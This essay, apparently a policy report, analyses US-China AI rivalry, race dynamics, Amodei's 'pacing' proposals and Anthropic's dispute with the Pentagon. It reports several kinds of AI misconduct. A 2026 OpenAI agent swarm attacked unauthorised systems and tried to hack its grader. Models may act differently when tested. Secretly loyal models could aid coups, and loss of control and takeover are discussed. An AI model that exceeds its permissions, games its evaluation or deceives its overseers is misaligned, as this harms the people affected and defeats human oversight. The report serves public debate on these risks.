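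The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither seems to have published an account of it by early December. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, had proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry was still accusing Washington of using the chip rules to suppress Chinese AI (蕭, *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*).

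### Whether pressure produced the talks

A supporter of Amodei's approach could argue, with some justification, that China agreed to negotiate because the United States was ahead and could make things worse. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China "needs to stop this spiral" of export controls, which gives Beijing a strong reason to stay on good terms with Trump. Xi's warm welcome, two days after the new rule, fits that explanation.

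But chip controls were already in force during the Geneva talks, so they can't alone explain why the 2026 talks went further. By 2026, AI had also become more dangerous, and Amodei had told ChinaTalk that compelling evidence of danger might lead the two powers to cooperate. Washington had approved H200 sales and the trade truce was holding, so China had less to fear from talking and would lose more if relations broke down.

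American officials have also offered reassurance. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change, though it still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). A favourable regional balance is a much smaller demand than Amodei's, and Amodei offers no equivalent assurance to a government that fears for its survival.

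Both countries also gain from cooperating on the subjects of the dialogue, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, which China would want even if it were ahead. China hasn't agreed to slow its AI development, accept American superiority or change how it governs, and its diplomats list two of those three issues among their red lines. Pressure may have helped bring China into talks about shared dangers, but China has so far made no known concession on the rivalry itself.

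## Whether racing for a lead makes loss of control more likely

The gravest shared danger from AI is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. It would harm the winner of a race as much as the loser. If racing to win makes loss of control more likely, the entente strategy could defeat itself even if every other part of it worked.

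### Tegmark's argument

Max Tegmark made this case in *The Hopium Wars*, in the same month that Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the West races to build AGI, China will race too.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety in order to finish first.
3. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.
4. Therefore, whichever side finishes first will probably lose control of what it has built, and both sides will lose.

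Tegmark calls the race for an AI lead a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

He thinks an American race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, which is too strong. The Chinese government doesn't seem to be racing so far, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American account of a race may be wrong about China's priorities. But American companies also compete with each other, so they could have reason to cut corners even if China didn't race.

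The argument depends mostly on the claim that control is unsolved. Tegmark says companies mostly train models not to say harmful things, which isn't the same as training them not to want harmful things. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi to hide his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, tools and other software, and considers research on controlling such combinations primitive. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and merely predict that they won't lose control.

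Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. The challenge is fair, but the lack of a plan doesn't prove that control will fail. Engineers made aircraft fairly safe through trial and error, though that method works only if people survive the errors and can learn from them.

### Tool AI

Tegmark would have countries build "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Examples include AI for medical research, self-driving cars and today's military AI, which commanders also want to keep under control. Each country would set binding safety standards, and companies could sell any tool that met them. AGI would stay off the market, like an unapproved drug, until its developer could show that it was controllable. The standards would also cover development, as safety standards already do for research that could start a pandemic.

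Tegmark expects governments to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, so the US wouldn't need a treaty with China first. The two countries could later align their rules and together press others to follow. He says the result could be called a détente, though smaller countries might find that pressure very similar to the entente's.

He wants a numerical safety guarantee, like the one for jet engines, which must fail less than once in a million hours. To be 95 per cent confident of that from testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without a failure, which several hundred engines could run in a year. Nobody can test AGI this way. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so running many of them doesn't give many independent tests. The model might also behave better when it detects a test, and the first serious failure could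 leave no chance to try again. The guarantee would have to come from mathematical proof or a much deeper understanding of how models work. Neither is available, so in practice the standard would ban AGI for an unknown length of time.

Another weakness is that a perfectly obedient AI could help someone build a disobedient one. Regulators would therefore also have to restrict what people do with controllable tools. Tegmark thinks AGI would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" for, because tool AI can deliver most of the benefits in the meantime. Someone who doubts that would expect to give up much more by waiting.

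### How much risk makes racing a mistake

A table with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of race differ. In it, winning safely is worth 100 and loss of control is worth 0.

| | You finish first | Your rival finishes first | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Suicide race | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Reality could lie anywhere between the two rows. Let p be the chance that a race ends in loss of control, and let R be the value of a rival's victory if the rival keeps control of its AI. For a country with an 80 per cent chance of finishing first, racing is worth

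(1 − p)(0.8 × 100 + 0.2R)

If the alternative to racing is worth A, racing stops being worthwhile when

p > 1 − A / (80 + 0.2R)

When both sides keep an agreement to stop, A is 70. When only one side stops, its rival finishes first but doesn't have to hurry. If the rival then has a 5 per cent chance of losing control, A is 0.95R.

| Value of a rival's victory (R) | An agreed stop beats racing if p is above | Stopping alone beats racing if p is above |
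|---|---|---|
| 70 | 26% | 29% |
| 40 | 20% | 57% |
| 10 | 15% | 88% |

The more someone fears a rival's victory, the more risk they should accept before stopping alone. Someone who thinks a lasting tyranny would be as bad as loss of control sets R at 0 and should never stop alone. But fear of a rival's victory should also lead people to accept an agreement at a lower level of risk, because they might lose the race. On these numbers, the people who most fear a Chinese victory have the most reason to want a deal that China would keep.

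The case for stopping alone depends on the rival being safer when it doesn't have to hurry. If the probability of losing control, p, is the same whoever finishes and however fast they go, it doesn't affect the comparison, and racing always beats stopping alone. Tegmark's pessimism about control is therefore a reason to stop only if China stops too, or if an American pause would slow everyone down. His plan depends on China adopting its own standards.

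A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* says Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent. In every row of the table, that range is too low to justify one side stopping alone, but most of the thresholds for an agreement fall within it. The commenter thinks the crucial question is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. Judging by the table, it also matters whether the alternative to racing is an agreement or a pause by one side.

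### Why racers cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to show why teams racing to build AI might neglect safety. In the model, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so a less capable team can win by taking more risks.

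When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and e is the enmity between the teams. Enmity is 0 if a team is just as happy for its rival to win, and 1 if it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The leader can't choose a higher level, because the follower would then find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.25, the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

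This formula partly supports both Amodei and Tegmark. A larger lead makes the leader safer, as Amodei argues, but enmity makes the leader less safe, and a coalition that declares it wants lasting superiority gives its rivals reason to fear its victory. If chip controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, the danger would stay the same.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Inspectors might still help by checking safety, but they could increase the danger if they mostly reveal how close the race is.

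A government that trusts itself more than its rival has an additional reason to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "saviour premium" and calculates it as

D × (own chance of keeping control − rival's chance of keeping control)

where D is the damage from losing control. If D is 1,000 and a government believes it would keep control 90 per cent of the time but its rival only 70 per cent, the premium is 200. That is twice the value of winning if the prize is worth 100. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong.

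### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that racing is a mistake even granting that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They cite Amodei as an example of the view they are criticising. They reason that such an advantage would require AI to improve extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and that control is probably hardest when AI improves that fast. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control.

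They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument doesn't prove that racing is a mistake. But the argument does make it hard to be confident both that a lead will be decisive and that the AI that provides it will be easy to control.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. The numbers from the earlier table show when a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. A country that secretly raced after its rival had stopped would be sure to finish first, and if it hurried to avoid discovery, it would get 100(1 − p). If p is above 30 per cent, that is less than the 70 it gets from keeping the agreement. So if R is 40 and p is between 20 and 30 per cent, both sides want an agreement but each is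 tempted to cheat. Above 30 per cent, each side has reason to keep the agreement as long as it knows the other is doing so.

They expect inspectors to be able to check this because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful now that the most capable models are commercial products.

In "Against Racing to AGI" (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how valuable winning would be. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and they argue that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of winning at much less risk. If they are right, finishing second is less bad than racers assume, so R is higher.

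*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert, Dung and colleagues (2026), presents a more detailed model. Two states can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. Both pause if a catastrophe would be costly enough, and both race if each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level. In some cases both would like to pause but don't trust each other. In others, the leader pauses while the follower races, hoping to overtake.

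Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited today but are becoming more favourable as people worry more about AI. Their 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of researchers, whose answers are guesses. Two of the co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Amodei's reply

In the 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States and China are evenly matched, America has "no options", because it has to worry both that Chinese AI is unsafe and that China will use it to dominate. If America were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months of that lead making its AI safe and still be in front. He favoured chip controls because they widen the lead without forcing America to hurry, although he admitted that the plan "may be futile".

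The two-year lead over China hasn't appeared. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind. Amodei wanted to spend a quarter of the lead on safety, which would now be about seven weeks.

A lead over China also doesn't give American companies time to spare, because they compete with each other. Anthropic's main rival, for example, is OpenAI. Amodei saw this problem and thought a law could solve it, because Congress can bind every American company at once, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. He was still proposing such a law in November 2026, almost two years later.

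Politicians may not want to give up any of the lead for safety either. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks said that because America is only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts". That is an argument against ever slowing down to work on safety.

### What happened in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI attacked computers they had not been told to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The OpenAI incident supports Tegmark's claim that companies can't reliably control what they build, although the economic damage was small and it was far from the permanent loss of control he fears.

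Both companies then paused some of their work. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models.

The pauses give Amodei's reply some support, since American companies stopped for weeks without losing the lead to China. But they paused because something had gone wrong, whereas Amodei had wanted them to use the lead to prevent such failures.

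### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In January 2026, according to Semafor, Amodei wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). But in September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

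Amodei gives two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. In 2025 he had told people who wanted a pause that their first task was to find compelling evidence of danger, and the incident seems to have given him some.

His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
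- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, partly because competition law restricts such agreements.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The essay keeps the American lead as a goal but puts agreement among democracies before agreement with China. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, it also supports chip controls and stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. It drops the 2024 call to scale quickly. None of the three new steps involves military superiority or a reward for countries that back the coalition, though Amodei hasn't said he has given up the military aim. Governments would also negotiate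 with adversaries instead of isolating them.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of the global step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The column points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes.

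A column in The New Indian Express also considers Amodei's essay in terms of a leader that pauses while the follower keeps racing. It argues that only greater fear of catastrophe will make the follower stop, and that taking away its chips won't help. This goes too far, because a follower with few chips has less chance of overtaking and so less reason to race. But the column is right to question the essay's balance. By its count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

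### Whether America can slow down and stay ahead

Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain this time without giving up America's lead. In the 2025 interview, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American labs closely. Chinese labs do this by distilling American models, reusing methods that American labs have already proven, and hearing about promising ideas. The table uses the midpoints of the two estimates and assumes that China doesn't deliberately slow down.

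| American delay | If China gains as much as now from following | If China gains nothing from following |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | US ahead by 0.5 months | US ahead by 7.5 months |
| 12 months | China ahead by 5.5 months | US ahead by 1.5 months |
| 24 months | China ahead by 17.5 months | China ahead by 10.5 months |

The truth is probably between the two columns, because followers have less to copy when the leader slows down. A one-year delay might therefore barely preserve the lead, but two years looks too long unless China also slows down or its chip shortage gets much worse.

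ChinaTalk is more optimistic, partly because it considers milder measures. It argues that limiting American labs' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If the labs kept building but waited longer to release each finished model, the lead might not shrink at all. But delaying releases wouldn't slow the growth of AI's abilities, so it would do less to prevent loss of control inside a lab.

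### How companies and governments answered

Altman agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. He wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and promised to let in embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk didn't expect research to slow but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents, which launched their attacks during a test.

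President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. He also rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The US and China have also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. So the US government has accepted some outside checks but hasn't agreed to slow down.

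The reaction from China was also hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, as calling the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. A Chinese reader could easily reach that conclusion, since the essay calls for cooperation but also for keeping China behind.

Companies that agreed to slow down might also be unable to tell whether they had. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers "pacing" to "pause". The programme's participants doubted that voluntary measures would last without legislation.

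At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic started with a weaker version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). That is close to the seven weeks that a quarter of the present lead would allow. Investors didn't immediately punish Anthropic for slowing down. The company was listed by then, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

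Embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. Zvi welcomes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but writes that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, and suspects that he wouldn't. If Amodei would support one, he and Tegmark disagree mainly about whether China would keep the agreement. Otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much the world would lose by waiting, which no Chinese concession could resolve.

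## Who would hold the power inside the democratic coalition

If companies learn to control powerful AI, it will do what somebody tells it to. The entente strategy assumes the orders will come from governments that answer to voters. But a democratic government could turn the AI against its own citizens, or a few people could use it to take over the government.

### How AI could make a coup easier

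Reluctant soldiers helped defeat the Moscow coup of 1991, and such reluctance can protect a democracy too. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, and some commanders didn't carry out orders to drag lawmakers out. Enough lawmakers got in to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

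Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that they all go along is

0.95^100 = 0.6%

If drones and AI officials cut the number of people a plot needs to five, the chance that none of them refuses rises to 77 per cent. This assumes that each person decides independently. In practice, one refusal may encourage others and fear may silence them, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to carry out.

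In January 2026 Amodei applied this argument to democracies. He wrote that their safeguards normally keep armies and intelligence agencies from turning on the population, but that AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around them. He added that the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

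In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought released in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. An insider at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that loyalty might spread to later models it helped build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI good enough to plan a takeover. The paper recommends that developers build models that refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most capable systems.

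The entente strategy would in some ways make it harder to check power inside the coalition. Hiding the coalition's best models from Chinese spies would also hide them from most of its own legislators and judges, and the coalition would be buying the drones that a coup would need. Amodei accepts the risk because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have AI. He also counts AI companies among those that might abuse AI. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they could use their products to brainwash their customers.

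### Amodei's limits on democratic governments

Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He regards using AI for mass propaganda or for mass surveillance of a country's own people as entirely illegitimate. He doesn't reject autonomous weapons or AI strategists, because democracies may need both to defend themselves, but he wants safeguards for them. In June 2026 he turned parts of the rule into policy.

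| Use of AI | Position in January 2026 | Proposal in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance at home | Never | Stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk |
| Mass propaganda at home | Never | None |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Only with great caution | Ban them at home, including for police, and make those for use abroad answer to courts, legislation and senior officials |
| AI for strategic decisions | Only with safeguards | Hold AI that directs weapons to the same standard |

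He thinks existing law leaves gaps because lawmakers didn't expect AI. The US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until recently nobody could sort through that many recordings, but the government could now use AI to work out the loyalties of most citizens from them. He would support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

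For autonomous weapons, he suggests giving a court or legal panel an "off switch", training the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority, or both. These measures could stop an openly unlawful order. They would help less in a crisis where two people both claim to be the lawful president, because the weapons would have to identify the legitimate one. An off switch would also be an obvious target for enemy hackers. Most of these protections need new laws, so they depend on the cooperation of the government they are meant to restrain.

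### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Amodei tried to hold his own government to part of this rule. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military use allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't directly see how the military used the model.

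In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but said that today's models are too unreliable to control them and that the necessary safeguards don't exist. The restriction on autonomous weapons could therefore end one day.

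On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential.

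The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Amodei largely accepts the first point. He wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and is free to choose its contractors, and he offered to help it switch to another.

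Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
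|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the law requires a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling without rejecting it, because the two laws define the risk differently. But the courts disagree about the government's motive.

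In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo, most of which the government no longer defended. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access its models after delivering them. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

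The appeals court majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation and people would die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that it had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The government also presented evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Amodei says the company never objected to any particular operation.

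On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one better odds because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it. For now, the California injunction blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can still make contractors remove Claude from military work.

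The Pentagon hasn't softened its position. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic and its products were "definitely supply chain risks", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader limits than the two restrictions described in the California ruling. The article also says the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

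### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two red lines as Anthropic and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had refused. Its ban on using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon directive it cites requires testing and review of such weapons but doesn't ban them.

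Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have ruled out mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) complained that the company offered no proof. On 2 March OpenAI published additional contract language that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies. That covers the loophole Amodei was most worried about, but not unintentional surveillance. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

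OpenAI relies more on technology than on its contract to limit how the military uses its models. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own safety filters and involves security-cleared staff, so it can check how they are used. Anthropic had no comparable way to check the military's version of Claude. The appeals court seems to think that a supplier is risky if it can limit its model. By that standard, OpenAI is arguably the riskier supplier. The government hasn't treated it that way, which gives some support to Lin's view that Anthropic's real offence was its criticism.

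The dispute suggests that a company can't enforce Amodei's rule by itself. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon had a replacement within hours. A law would bind every supplier and answer the objection that an unelected executive shouldn't set limits on the military. But Anthropic was able to sue its government and keep criticising it during a war, and it won in one court. No company in Beijing could do the same, which supports Amodei's belief that powerful AI is safer in democratic hands, provided the courts stay independent.

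### What the allies could decide

The surveillance limits that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated protect Americans. Amodei explicitly supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and American agencies treat German and Japanese citizens as foreigners. An ally could therefore join the coalition without either company's red line on surveillance protecting its citizens.

Under Amodei's June 2026 plan, members would stay sovereign, but he doesn't say how they would decide matters that affect all of them, such as when to threaten a rival or whether to slow down. Most of the computing power and leading labs are in the United States, so its government could in practice decide alone.

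The US government can also restrict allies' access to AI models. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026 because it feared that users could bypass their safeguards. It lifted the controls a few weeks later, after agreeing on protections with the company. Even if the concern was legitimate, a foreign hospital or army that depended on those models would have had no say in the decision.

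Some allies have objected to this kind of dependence. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that like-minded democracies should work together on AI so that they wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (giant cloud companies). At the Paris summit in February 2025, France, Canada, Japan and India signed a statement on inclusive AI with China, while the United States and Britain declined to sign. The statement had little practical force, but it shows that democracies don't always follow Washington on AI.

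Allies do have some leverage, because the chip supply chain runs through their territory.

| Ally | What it could withhold | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | ASML needs American components |
| Taiwan | Most of the leading AI chips | It depends on American weapons and might need American help against China |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | The American firm Micron makes it too, and US troops help defend the country |
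| Japan | Chipmaking chemicals and equipment | It relies on the United States for defence |

Cutting off supplies would also hurt the ally's own companies, so threats of smaller refusals are more believable. An ally could decline to tighten its export controls on China, turn down American data centres or use Chinese open-weight models. Washington needs the Dutch and Japanese governments for the first step of the strategy, so they could ask for a say in the later steps before agreeing to the first.

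Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows that a promise of consultation between allies may not last. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States each promised not to use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and close cooperation resumed only in 1958, when Britain had more to offer.

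An ally might instead ask for shared physical control. Between 1959 and 1963, launching the American Thor missiles based in Britain required both a British and an American officer to turn a key. This arrangement would work badly for AI, because the United States could run another copy of the model on its own computers. Allies would be better protected by having their own chips and capable models, as the Oxford proposal for "bridge powers" recommends.

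### Whether the strategy serves the companies

Critics also suspect that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit most from the strategy. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticises the industry, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that talk of a race with China helps AI companies resist regulation and win government support. Tegmark only hints at this charge in his remark about tobacco and oil. If Current Affairs were right that the threat from China is baseless, companies would be profiting from a fear they had helped spread.

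The charge fits chip controls and military contracts fairly well. But Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Its refusal to change its terms for the Pentagon put far more at risk. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports the company's claim that its exclusion from military work has cost it billions of dollars in business. These figures come from Anthropic, and its stand may also have attracted customers and staff, but a company that cared only about sales would probably have agreed to the change.

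Amodei has also asked for regulation that would restrict his own company. He supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose their safety practices. In June 2026 he proposed that outside experts test every model above a certain size and that the government be able to block unsafe ones, much as it can ground aircraft. The power to block a model would threaten Anthropic's revenue more than a small competitor's. Sceptics can still object that large companies can afford the tests more easily than small ones, but this is true of most safety rules.

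OpenAI's record is more mixed. It told the government that Anthropic, one of its main competitors, shouldn't be designated a supply chain risk, and it asked for every lab to get the same contract terms. But it also took the military work on the day Anthropic lost it.

The strategy would give AI company leaders a great deal of power, even if they are sincere. Amodei writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that companies need more separation of power than is usual in business. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Neither American voters nor allied governments choose its trustees. Since its stock market listing on 19 November, Anthropic has also had public shareholders, who may be less willing to give up revenue.
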